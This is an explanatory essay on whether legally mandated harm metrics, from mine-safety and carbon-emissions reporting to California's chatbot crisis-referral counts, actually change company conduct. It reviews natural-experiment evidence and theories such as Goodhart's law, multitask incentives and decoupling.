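# Do mandated harm metrics change what AI companies do?

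## What harm metrics are and how their effect is measured

A harm metric is a number that tracks damage to people or the environment, such as deaths in a mine, tonnes of carbon dioxide from a factory, or the number of times a chatbot failed a user who talked about suicide. A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report specified information to the public, investors or a regulator. When a government mandates a harm metric, a company must publish the number but can decide what to do about it. Legislators hope that publicity will push the company to reduce the harm. They had tried this on mines and restaurants well before 2025, when California extended it to AI companies.

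The mining rule comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a US law mostly about banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, implemented it through the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). Companies that file reports with the SEC and operate US mines must list each mine's serious safety violations, the penalties inspectors proposed, and the number of mining-related deaths. U.S. Steel's *Mine Safety Disclosure* for 2020 is a table with a column for deaths, marked "Unaudited", which means the figures had no assurance (an independent check).

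The UK Government's *The Companies Act 2006 (Strategic Report and Directors’ Report) Regulations 2013* (2013) requires companies with shares on a stock exchange to state their yearly greenhouse gas emissions, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, from the fuel they burn, the facilities they run and the energy they buy. They must also explain their method, repeat the previous year's figure and give at least one ratio, such as tonnes per million pounds of sales. Without a ratio, a drop in emissions caused by selling half a company's factories would look like a change to cleaner production.

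The AI example is weaker because it measures how often a safeguard is used. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators of chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user to report, yearly from July 2027, how often they referred users to a crisis service. A rise could mean more users in distress, better detection or just more users. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, an earlier draft would have required counts of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count is much closer to a harm metric, but the final law omits it, along with the regular independent audits that the draft required.

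Investors and companies classify harm metrics under environmental, social and governance (ESG), the usual label for nonfinancial reporting. Carbon emissions count as environmental, and miners' deaths and harm to chatbot users count as social. Most ESG reports also describe policies and commitments at length, so a company can publish a long ESG report with very few harm metrics.

### What a law can require

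Laws loosely called "transparency laws" can require different kinds of disclosure. A count of harm gives a number that readers can compare with the previous year's. A description of policies explains how the company plans to prevent harm. An incident report covers one event soon after it happens. A risk assessment estimates harm that has not happened yet.

One law can combine several of these. Mining companies publish the count in their regular reports and must file a separate report when inspectors issue certain shutdown orders. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It requires the largest of them to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments. It also requires incident reports to the state, but it does not require a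 regular count of harm.

This matters for judging whether a mandate worked, because a policy description can get longer every year while the number of injuries stays the same. Incident reports can be added up into a count, but only if everyone uses the same definition of an incident and somebody does the adding. A risk assessment is the hardest of these documents to check, but it may be the most useful for a harm that would be catastrophic the first time, since the count would stay at zero until it happened.

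### Material to whom?

Most reporting laws use a materiality test to determine what a company may leave out. Under financial materiality, a company has to report a risk only if it matters to a reasonable investor. Double materiality also covers harm the company causes to others, even if that harm never costs the company anything.

The SEC's rulebook shows how much the filter can remove. Under the SEC's *Legal proceedings* (2014), a company can generally omit a damages claim worth no more than 10 percent of its current assets. A hypothetical mining company with current assets of $1 billion would have a threshold of $100 million, so it would not need to mention a $5 million lawsuit from the family of a dead miner. The next item in the rulebook, the mine safety rule, has no such threshold, so the company would have to include the death in the table regardless of its financial cost.

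The European Union uses double materiality, which *Simplified, not abandoned*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, describes as covering both impacts on people and planet and sustainability risks to the business. In 2026 the EU limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, as the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* records, but it kept double materiality. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) also cuts back the detailed standards and favours numbers over narrative. The expert draft behind it removed 61 percent of the mandatory datapoints. The revised standards are now in force, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*.

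The choice of materiality test could determine whether a chatbot company has to report harm to its users. Suppose its product harms a few hundred vulnerable users who bring in almost no revenue. Under financial materiality, the company doesn't have to report this until lawsuits or lost customers become large enough to matter to investors, whereas the harm itself can trigger the duty to report under double materiality. But the company still makes the first judgment about what is material, and under the revised EU standards it must leave out whatever is not, with a few exceptions. It would have much less discretion if it had to report a flat count, as mines do for deaths.

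### Real effects and reporting effects

A real effect is a change in what a company does. A reporting effect is a change in the content, length or tone of its reports while its conduct stays the same. The two are easy to confuse because outsiders can read the reports but can't see most of the conduct.

A mandate has a real effect when it causes an AI company to change what it does. The company might delay a release to fix a problem after seeing a bad test result that it will have to publish. It might alter a product, for example by making a companion chatbot break off a role-play when a user mentions self-harm. Or it might fund safeguards, paying for monitoring staff and computing power with money it would otherwise have spent elsewhere. A release that slipped by two months because the servers weren't ready doesn't count. Nor does a longer safety report, or a new ethics committee unless it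 goes on to delay, alter or fund something.

A company can change its conduct without reducing harm. For example, a chatbot operator could make its detector more sensitive, show the hotline number twice as often and report twice as many referrals. The product would have changed, but the referral count wouldn't show whether fewer users came to harm. Researchers call this gap between an organisation's practice and the result it wanted "decoupling", a term they also use for gaps between its reports and its daily practice.

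### Comparing two changes

Suppose injuries fall after a disclosure mandate takes effect. They might have fallen anyway, because machines got safer or the economy slowed. Difference-in-differences is the standard way to deal with this. It compares the change in companies under the rule with the change in similar companies outside it. With invented numbers, in injuries per thousand workers:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
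|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under the rule | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Companies outside the rule | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The estimated effect is the change at companies under the rule minus the change at those outside it: −2 − (−1) = −1, or one fewer injury. Because injuries also fell by one at companies outside the rule, a before-and-after comparison of only the covered companies would overstate the effect as two fewer injuries.

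The calculation assumes that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount (the "parallel trends" assumption). The groups don't need to start at the same level. But if the covered companies were already closing their most dangerous mines and would have reached 8 without the rule, the method still gives an effect of −1, even though the rule did nothing. Researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the rule. Similar trends support the assumption but can't prove that they would have continued.

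Displacement, the movement of harm from where it is counted to where it is not, causes a worse error. Suppose injuries in both groups would have fallen from 10 to 9 without the rule, but the covered companies respond to it by handing dangerous work to companies outside it. Covered injuries fall to 8, while the others stay at 10. The estimate is now −2 − 0 = −2, which makes the rule look effective, but if the groups are the same size, it has prevented no injuries.

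Mining suits the method because the government's mine safety agency already published inspections, violations and accidents for every US mine, as the SEC noted when it adopted its rule. Researchers can therefore compare mines the rule covers with mines it doesn't, starting before the rule, using records kept separately from the companies' reports to investors. Government inspectors record the violations, but mine operators report the accidents and injuries themselves. AI is harder to study this way. California's chatbot law covers every operator with users in the state, which leaves few obvious companies for comparison. Its reporting duty also supplies no counts from earlier years, so a company's first published figure can't show a change.

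### Why require disclosure at all

In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argued early on that AI regulation should start with disclosure. He pointed out that companies running large AI models already collect data on how people use them, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and filter outputs, but regulators see almost none of this. O'Reilly proposed that the companies agree on a set of the operating metrics they themselves use to manage their services and prevent misuse, and report them regularly. Regulators would then require the best of these practices.

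O'Reilly's model is accounting. Medieval merchants kept books to track how their own ventures were doing, and governments began requiring standard accounts only much later. An advantage of this approach for AI is that nobody outside the company has to invent a metric. A number that managers use to make decisions is also harder to fake, since they would be misleading themselves, although a company could still keep one figure for internal use and publish another. O'Reilly contrasted this with the AI principles published by dozens of organisations, which promise to avoid unfair bias but don't specify what happens when a system is less accurate for some skin colours.

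O'Reilly's essay cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who noted that harms to society as a whole need broader and longer measurement than companies usually carry out. O'Reilly's proposal leaves this gap open, because a mandate to disclose existing metrics won't produce data that no company has had a reason to collect.

O'Reilly went on to co-direct the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, which aimed to write "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". The project's *One Year Later* (2025) conceded that a standard language was hard to find for such a young technology, and that "we didn't get very far initially". The project turned to telemetry, the logs and performance data that software companies already record automatically, and to technical protocols with disclosure built in. The accounting analogy makes this setback unsurprising. Accountants had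 a common unit, money, and yet by the project's own history, the board that now sets American accounting standards dates from 1973, about four decades after the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934.

The market did not supply the missing disclosure. Tech Policy Press's *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It’s a Market in Need of Disclosure* argued in 2025 that leading AI companies were private and that publicly listed ones disclosed "only platitudes".

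### The sceptics

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) say they think mandated disclosure is a mistake in general. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three US states and surveyed the research on whether such rules work, mostly for borrowers, patients and consumers. They conclude that mandates regularly fail and that the failure is inherent in the method. A mandate works only if legislators pick the right information, companies assemble and deliver it faithfully, and recipients read it, understand it and act on it.

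The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) argues that simpler forms don't make mandated disclosure work. It describes a mortgage form that a US consumer agency designed carefully and that did well in experiments. At an actual closing, that form is one of at least 50 the borrower gets, which often total more than a hundred pages. Legislators all draw on the same limited public attention, and none has the power to reduce the number of forms.

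They also have a political explanation for why mandates keep spreading. Companies prefer disclosure to other regulation, and legislators can pass a disclosure law and consider the problem dealt with. A useless mandate can therefore do damage by letting legislators skip the harder work of writing a better rule.

Eric Orts, a professor of business ethics, replied in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that critics of mandated disclosure had overreached. He cited energy labels, fuel economy figures and greenhouse gas reporting as counterexamples, and argued that having to produce a number can prompt a company to review itself, regardless of who reads the result. This is plausible, but Orts offers little evidence that it happens. He defends greenhouse gas reporting mostly by asking what is wrong with it.

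The evidence about consumers applies only partly to harm metrics. Borrowers sign a mortgage a few times in a lifetime, whereas regulators, fund managers and safety directors look at injury figures every year, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. They also concede that disclosure worked when Los Angeles County put a single, easily understood hygiene grade in each restaurant's window. Customers seem to have responded, and restaurants got cleaner. Their political argument is harder to dismiss, because an AI company has the same reason as a mortgage lender to prefer a reporting duty to a rule that limits what it can sell.

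## Why publishing a number might change conduct, or only the number

A published number doesn't reduce harm until somebody acts on it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes this process as a six-part "action cycle". A disclosure rule produces new information. The people who might use it notice it, understand it, and change what they do. The company then notices the change and responds.

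The cycle can fail at any of these steps, or it can be completed without achieving the rule's purpose. The US made food companies print nutrition labels partly to reduce heart disease. If shoppers use the labels to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the rule has changed what they buy without serving that purpose.

Whether people use a number depends largely on how well it fits decisions they already make. Fung and colleagues argue that it must be worth having, available when and where people make those decisions, and easy to understand. They examined eight US disclosure systems and singled out three as highly effective: company accounts, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage lending data. They picked mature systems with strong public backing, so three in eight isn't a success rate for disclosure in general. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) looked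 at eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

### Investors, customers and neighbours

Suppose a mining company reports twice as many deaths as the year before. Some investors expect fines and lawsuits and sell their shares. If the share price falls far enough, managers who hold shares or need to raise money have a reason to make the mines safer. A large investor might instead keep its shares and press the directors for changes. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, a research review by Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019), concludes that reporting mandates often change what companies do because investors and others respond, or because managers expect them to.

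The main problem with relying on investors is motive. An investor who cares only about returns has no reason to act on a harm that falls entirely on other people. Christensen and colleagues note that some investors do care about such harm for its own sake. Even they need usable information, and about half of SEC-registered companies gave generic or boilerplate information on sustainability. Requiring a count would fix the vagueness, but it wouldn't give investors who care only about returns a reason to act.

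Customers can respond more quickly. Los Angeles County grades restaurants' hygiene A, B or C, using a 100-point checklist that covers things like rodent droppings and hand washing. Diners see the grade as they decide where to eat, and there is usually another restaurant nearby, so the owner sees revenue change. According to research that Fung and colleagues cite, revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

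Hospitals show how the same idea can fail. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. State rules on disclosing errors did little to change this. It can take an investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable complication, so the count was poor. Patients in an emergency can't choose their hospital, insurance limits the choice of many others, and those who can choose mostly follow the advice of their doctor or family.

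People who live near a factory have even less leverage. Moving house is expensive, and the factory's owner loses nothing when residents leave. They can embarrass the company through the press, but how well this works depends on how well journalists interpret the numbers. US factories report toxic releases in pounds. Journalists treated pounds as a measure of danger and published lists of the "worst polluters". This encouraged managers to cut total weight, even though the risk depended on how poisonous each chemical was and who was exposed to it.

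Chatbot users can switch products in minutes, so they seem more like diners choosing a restaurant than neighbours who would have to move house. But a user in crisis, or one attached to a particular companion, will find it hard to compare safety figures. Parents and schools may be more likely to use them.

### Rivals, managers and regulators

Companies also read each other's reports. In *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD*, a study of an EU reporting directive, Ernst draws on earlier research to explain the possible effects. A company that performs worse than its peers comes under pressure to catch up, while one that is already ahead has less reason to change. Companies may also copy each other's activities.

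Comparing companies puts pressure on the worst ones only if their numbers are comparable. If each AI company decides for itself what counts as an incident, the worst one can choose a definition narrow enough to place it mid-ranking. Comparison also creates little pressure when the whole industry is equally bad. And when companies copy each other, they spread the most visible practices, whether or not those practices work.

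Managers can learn from a number even if no outsider reads it. A bank that has to tabulate its lending by neighbourhood may find customers it had overlooked, and some US banks did. A safety officer who has spent years asking for money to fix a problem can point out that the figure is about to become public. Orts defended disclosure in this way, as a prompt for self-review. This doesn't work if the compliance department compiles the figure once a year and no engineer sees it. It also adds little when managers already had the number. O'Reilly's proposal to publish the metrics that AI companies already use would therefore lose most of this benefit, though the numbers would be harder to fake and managers could still learn from their rivals' figures.

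A regulator can use disclosed data to decide whom to investigate. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, strengthened in 1989, makes banks report their lending by race, gender, income and area. Campaigners used the figures to build public cases against particular banks. Regulators used them to tighten enforcement and to help decide whether to let banks merge. Fung and colleagues rate the system as highly effective, but they also cite research showing that banks tended to improve their lending before applying for a merger. That timing suggests that much of the improvement came from the regulators' power to refuse mergers. A regulator without that power, or without the staff to read the figures, could have done less with them.

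Companies sometimes act before their numbers are published. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the US government first published data on their releases. Any cuts made before the first report benefit the public, but researchers will miss them if their comparison starts with that report.

### When one harm counts and another doesn't

All these routes push a company to improve its number. But a company usually causes several kinds of harm and has limited staff to work on them.

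Imagine an AI company with ten safety engineers, five working on each of two harms. The first five engineers assigned to a harm each prevent 20 incidents a year. Another five would prevent only 8 each, because the easy fixes are gone. A new law then requires the company to publish a count of the first harm, and the company moves all ten engineers to that harm.

| Incidents removed per year | Counted harm | Uncounted harm | Total |
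|---|---|---|---|
| Five engineers on each harm | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| All ten on the counted harm | 140 | 0 | 140 |

The published results improve by 40 percent while the total falls by 30 percent. Nobody has lied, and an auditor would find the published count correct.

The economic theory behind this comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which models an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who may therefore spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking well.

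In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer chooses how much to pay for each unit of measured performance. When the two tasks compete for the worker's time, the best rate of pay has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. With the ten engineers, moving one gains 8 incidents and loses 20. Each engineer who joins one team leaves the other, so the fraction is 1. The result is 8 − 20 × 1 = −12, which is negative, so the company should get no reward for improving the count.

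Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage even when their employer could measure part of their work well. Governments may still sometimes be right to mandate a single harm metric, for two reasons.

The fixed wage works in the model because the worker is willing to put in some effort without a bonus, but a company may not be. If all ten engineers had been building new features before the law, moving five of them to the counted harm would remove 100 incidents without reducing other safety work. The tasks may also help each other. A better logging system could reveal both harms, which makes the fraction negative and strengthens the case for rewarding the measured task. The outcome depends on whether the company improves the count with new resources or with resources taken from other safety work.

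Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a partial remedy, splitting the jobs so that one person gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weaker ones. For the AI company, this would mean a separate team for uncounted harms, with a budget that managers can't divert when the published figure looks bad.

### When the number stops tracking the harm

In the engineers' example, the count stays accurate. Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which pressure to improve a number makes it stop measuring what it was supposed to measure.

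In the memoir *Whither Now?*, the economist Charles Goodhart describes helping to show, at the Bank of England around 1970, that the amount of money people held had a stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as an argument for dropping direct limits on lending, since it could apparently control the money supply through interest rates alone. Banks then competed for deposits by offering rates so much better that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. The money supply rose sharply, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Similar relationships were breaking down in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch. Goodhart turned this into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference.

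The popular version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too sweeping, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show mathematically. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. For a harm metric, take G as the real reduction in harm from some action, and M as the reduction in the published count. A company that wants the best count picks the actions with the highest M. Some score highly because they prevent a lot of harm, and others because ξ is large.

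The result depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If discrepancies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), large ones are so rare that the actions with the best counts are still mostly good ones. The correlation between count and goal fades, but extremely slowly. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme successes, the actions with the best counts are mostly those with large discrepancies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the measure further is merely useless, and "strong" when it does damage. They estimate that with such heavy-tailed discrepancies, even when measure and goal have a 0.99 correlation, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent of options can be counterproductive. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) builds on the same equation and includes a "no Goodhart" case, where the measure stays informative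 however strongly people optimize for it.

So it matters how far a company could lower its count by changing how it counts. A chatbot operator that has to publish failed responses to users in crisis might cut them by a fifth with a year of engineering. It might cut the reported number by nine-tenths in an afternoon by narrowing its definition of "crisis". A discrepancy that extreme produces the strong version. Some US manufacturers made "paper" reductions of this kind in their reported toxic releases, by changing definitions or estimation methods. A mining company has fewer such options for deaths, although it can still dispute what caused one.

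An independent audit with fixed definitions would help a lot here. It would do nothing about the ten engineers.

### Decoupling

A company can also comply with a reporting rule without letting it affect anything else. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, traces this idea to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who described in 1977 how outside pressure leads organisations to adopt rules that don't match their internal needs. The organisation keeps the official structure because lawmakers and the public expect one, while its staff keep working in the way that suits the job. A safety department with no say over products is a typical result. The arrangement can be quite stable because managers, who would be embarrassed if the gap between structure and practice were exposed, have good reason to keep inspections shallow.

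Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between policy and practice has distracted researchers from a more common and more important gap between means and ends. In the second gap, an organisation follows its policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. They expect such organisations to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals. An AI company might honestly run every required safety test, hire people to document the results and revise the list of tests each year, while users are harmed in ways none of the tests cover.

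The obvious way to close the first gap can widen the second. When outsiders can't easily see what companies do or what results from it, rule-makers tend to write concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives to follow them. Wijen argues that such rules get companies to comply but leave them little room to adapt to a problem that varies by place and that nobody fully understands. Wijen writes about voluntary sustainability standards, and regulators enforcing a legal mandate have better tools for detecting cheating. Still, Wijen's description of a field where practices, causes and results are all hard to observe fits AI rather well.

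This is an argument for counting harms instead of safety procedures, where possible. A count of harms measures the outcome itself, so a company can't satisfy it just by following a procedure. But the count may be harder to collect and easier to dispute.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Everything so far assumes that the company measures the harm, but it may have a financial reason not to. If its study finds that a product hurts people, they can later use the study in court as evidence that the company knew.

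Suppose a company sees a 50 percent chance that one of its chatbot's features harms users. A study would cost $1 million. If the harm is real, finding it would let the company fix the feature and save $6 million in future claims and lost customers. But the record would also add $10 million to what it expects to pay for harm already done. In millions of dollars, the expected gain from the study is

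0.5 × (6 − 10) − 1 = −3

A company that considers only its own finances won't run the study, even if the fix would spare its users far more than $3 million in harm. With these numbers, the study pays only if the added liability is below $4 million.

The incentive not to look for harms isn't always this strong. Courts can hold a company responsible for what it should have known, so ignorance is a weak defense, and an unfixed product keeps generating new claims. But a badly written mandate could strengthen the incentive. If a company must publish the harms it "knows of", finding one also brings bad publicity. A duty to look for a specified harm by a specified method prevents the company from choosing not to look, though it could still look half-heartedly.

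Even without lawsuits, a hospital can be punished for looking for its errors. Staff may not realise they have made an error, so a hospital that searches its records carefully will report more errors than an equally dangerous one that doesn't. Readers who take the counts at face value will think the hospital that searched is more dangerous.

### How to tell the theories apart

These theories can all be true in different places, but they predict different findings after a mandate takes effect.

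| Theory | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Investors, customers or neighbours apply pressure | Harm falls most where outsiders can act on the number and the count is hard to manipulate |
| Rivals compare themselves | Companies with the worst published figures improve most |
| Managers learn | Companies that had never collected the number improve, even if it stays confidential |
| Regulators find targets | Harm falls where the regulator can punish a company or refuse it something |
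| Multitask model | The counted harm falls and uncounted harms at the same company rise |
| Goodhart's law | The company's count falls, but independent records of the same harm don't |
| Policy and practice are decoupled | Reports and policies grow, while budgets and products stay the same |
| Means and ends are decoupled | Practice changes as the policy requires, but harm doesn't fall |
| Companies avoid measuring | Internal studies become rarer where their findings create the most legal exposure |

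Some of these patterns can arise by chance. Companies with the worst figures in one year tend to look better the next, because part of a very bad year is usually bad luck. Researchers who want to attribute the improvement to comparison with rivals need to show that companies under the rule improved more than companies outside it with equally bad figures.

An independent record of the harm is especially valuable. Los Angeles restaurants could have learned to please inspectors without making their food any safer, but they could not manipulate the number of hospital admissions for food-related illness. The fall in admissions is therefore much better evidence of safer food than a rise in grades. With AI, the company often defines, detects and counts the incidents itself, and nobody else keeps a record. Most of the theories of failure predict weak effects in that situation, and researchers would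 also have the most trouble telling whether the effects were weak.

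## Natural experiments on rules that count one harm

Legislators don't assign disclosure rules at random, but they sometimes come close unintentionally, by covering listed companies and not private ones, or plants above a certain size and not smaller ones. Researchers can then use the companies or plants left out as a comparison group, in what they call a natural experiment. The most useful cases concern mine safety and greenhouse gases, because someone had usually been recording the harm for years before companies had to publish it.

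### Mine safety records that were already public

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, got the mine safety rule into the Dodd-Frank Act and explained that companies had no duty to disclose their safety records publicly. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects mines, had already been publishing each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually posting inspection results within a day. The new rule made companies copy part of this database into their reports to investors.

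That makes the rule an unusually clean test of salience, meaning how likely people are to notice information that they could already have found. When a rule forces out a new number, conduct might change because outsiders learn something, or because the company has measured the harm for the first time. Neither explanation works well here. MSHA's site ranked about 54,000th among US websites, and it often listed a mine under a subsidiary or joint venture, so adding up one parent company's violations took real effort. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment conglomerate, owned several mines through an energy business. After the rule, the figures appeared together under the parent's name, in a document that its top managers have to certify every quarter. (Some of those managers may never have seen the total before, so a little learning could be mixed in.)

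*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 SEC-registered companies under the rule with all other mines, using data from 2002 to 2013. The first outcome was the number of citations, the notices inspectors issue for violations, per hour of inspection, so that a mine wouldn't look worse just because inspectors spent longer there. The second was the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time miners.

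Citations and injuries at the covered mines fell by about 11 percent and 13 percent, respectively, relative to the other mines. The drop in injuries amounts to roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 miners.

This could be wrong in several ways. Inspectors might have gone easy on covered mines once they knew that investors would see severe citations. If so, they would probably have downgraded severe violations to minor ones, which companies don't have to publish, and minor citations would have risen, but they fell too. Severe citations fell somewhat more, so some leniency is possible, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The multitask model predicts that a company will neglect whatever it doesn't have to publish, but the fall in minor citations suggests that covered mines didn't neglect this closely related kind of violation.

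Injury data have a different problem, because they come from mine operators. A miner with a safety bonus may also keep quiet about a sprained wrist. Christensen and colleagues therefore counted only injuries that led to at least a week off work, permanent disability or death. These are hard to hide, and an operator who misreports one risks up to five years in prison. Inspectors' citations fell by a similar amount, which makes it less likely that the drop in reported injuries came from underreporting.

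The rule's timing is a harder problem. Congress passed it because of a disaster, and large public companies might have responded to the outrage more than small private ones even if they hadn't had to add a table to their annual reports. To check this, the researchers looked at 2006, when the Sago mine disaster caused a similar spike in newspaper coverage and Google searches and led to a safety law for all mines. Both groups of mines responded to that law in much the same way, and their earlier trends were also similar. This is about as good as the evidence gets without a real experiment, though the check relies on a single earlier disaster.

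Along with the improvement, the amount of coal dug per hour of work fell by 7.1 percent at covered coal mines relative to other coal mines. With wages of $25 an hour, output of four tons an hour and coal at $50 a ton, labour comes to 12.5 percent of revenue, so the slowdown cost about 0.9 percent of revenue. This drop in output is some of the best evidence that work in the mines changed, because a company that only reclassified its injuries would have had no reason to dig more slowly.

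### Why a table in an annual report might make mines safer

The main explanation the researchers suggest is that investors react to the filings. When an inspector issues an order because miners are in imminent danger, a covered US company has to report it to the SEC in a separate filing within four business days. In the two days after such a filing, the company's share price fell by an average of 0.41 percent relative to the market, and by 0.77 percent if the filing was about a coal mine. Before the rule, when these orders appeared only on MSHA's website, share prices didn't noticeably move. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in quarters with a filing, and funds that advertise socially responsible investing reduced them most.

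These price effects are small, and several are barely statistically significant. Three-quarters of the companies never filed such a report. If investors drove the improvement, it must have been largely because managers feared a bad report. Embarrassment may have mattered as much as the share price, but market data don't measure it.

Mine violations also cost companies money. MSHA imposed over $152 million in fines in 2011 and can shut a mine down, so even investors who don't care about miners have some reason to read the table.

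### The UK carbon rule, and how 18 percent became 8

As with the mine rule, some of the data was already public before the UK's 2013 rule on greenhouse gas reporting. Large industrial plants were each reporting their emissions to a public EU register, because the EU's emissions trading system required them to hold an allowance for every tonne. The UK rule added a total for the whole company in its annual report.

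In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) traced plants in the register to their ultimate owners and added up each owner's emissions. They compared 24 listed UK companies with 104 listed companies from other EU countries, from 2009 to 2018. Emissions at the UK companies fell by about 8 percent relative to the others. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10 percent, which suggests that the companies weren't just shrinking. Their profit margins didn't change significantly.

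The data are a particular strength because accredited outsiders verify the figures in the register, and did so in the same way before and after the rule. Two other research teams also found reductions under the same UK rule, but they relied on companies' voluntary reports about themselves or on estimates by private data providers.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In an earlier version, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2019), in *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure?*, put the reduction at about 18 percent over three years. The rule and the register were the same, but much of the design changed between the two versions:

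| | 2019 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2008–2016 | 2009–2018 |
| Plants | 533 | 729 |
| Comparison group | Listed companies in other EU countries, plus unlisted UK companies | Listed companies in other EU countries only |
| Adjustment for national differences | A separate allowance for every country in every year | National income and producer prices |
| Estimated reduction | About 18% | About 8% |

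The 2021 version combines plants by company for its main results, and the 2019 version doesn't. This difference doesn't explain the change, because the 2021 estimate for single plants is also about 8 percent.

The comparison group probably accounts for a good part of the gap. When the 2019 version used only foreign listed companies for comparison, the reduction was about 16 percent for companies that had never published their emissions, and there was no clear reduction for those that had already done so voluntarily. Voluntary reporters made up about half of the UK companies in the 2019 sample and more than two-thirds in the 2021 sample, so the average reduction would be smaller in the 2021 sample. The longer period and the different adjustments may also have contributed, and with only 24 companies under the rule, a few unusual ones can change the result a lot.

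Both versions support the claim that emissions fell. Anyone quoting a size should use the 8 percent, and should remember how far it moved.

The UK study has other limits. The same 2013 regulations also introduced reporting on human rights and on the diversity of directors and staff, so the carbon figure wasn't the only change. The researchers left out power stations because the UK raised the price of carbon for them in the same year, which was sensible but excludes one of the largest sources of emissions. They also measured only companies' direct emissions, which fall when a factory shuts its boiler and buys electricity instead, even if the power station is no cleaner.

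### What rivals do with each other's numbers

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires industrial facilities, mostly those that emit at least 25,000 tons a year, to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rather than in company annual reports. Producing the energy for 2,200 homes emits about that much in a year. The EPA publishes the figures for each facility, but the program doesn't require anyone to cut emissions.

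Most facilities outside the power industry first measured their greenhouse gas emissions in 2010, and the EPA published the first figures in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this gap to separate the effect of publishing emissions from the effect of measuring them. It compared US facilities with Canadian ones, which already published their emissions under a similar rule. After the EPA's first release, US facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent relative to Canadian ones.

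Tomar argues that managers compared their facilities with their rivals'. The data often covered individual boilers or furnaces, so a cement works manager who knew roughly how much a local competitor produced could work out which of them used less fuel per ton of cement. After the data were published, the spread of emissions within an industry shrank by 20 to 31 percent. The facilities that looked dirtiest compared with their rivals tended to cut emissions the most.

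That last pattern could just be the usual rebound from a bad year, so Tomar tested for this. A facility's ranking predicted its later cuts when Tomar calculated it from figures that were public at the time, but not when it was based on newer figures that the EPA hadn't yet released. If facilities had just been recovering from a bad year, the newer figures should have predicted the cuts at least as well.

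Tomar also found no significant reduction in emissions when facilities began measuring and reporting to the EPA but the public couldn't yet see the results. This counts against the idea that measurement alone leads managers to reduce a harm. The finding may not apply to other harms, though, because factories pay for fuel and their managers had a reason to track its use long before the EPA asked. Tomar had to estimate emissions for 2008 and 2009, since most facilities hadn't recorded them.

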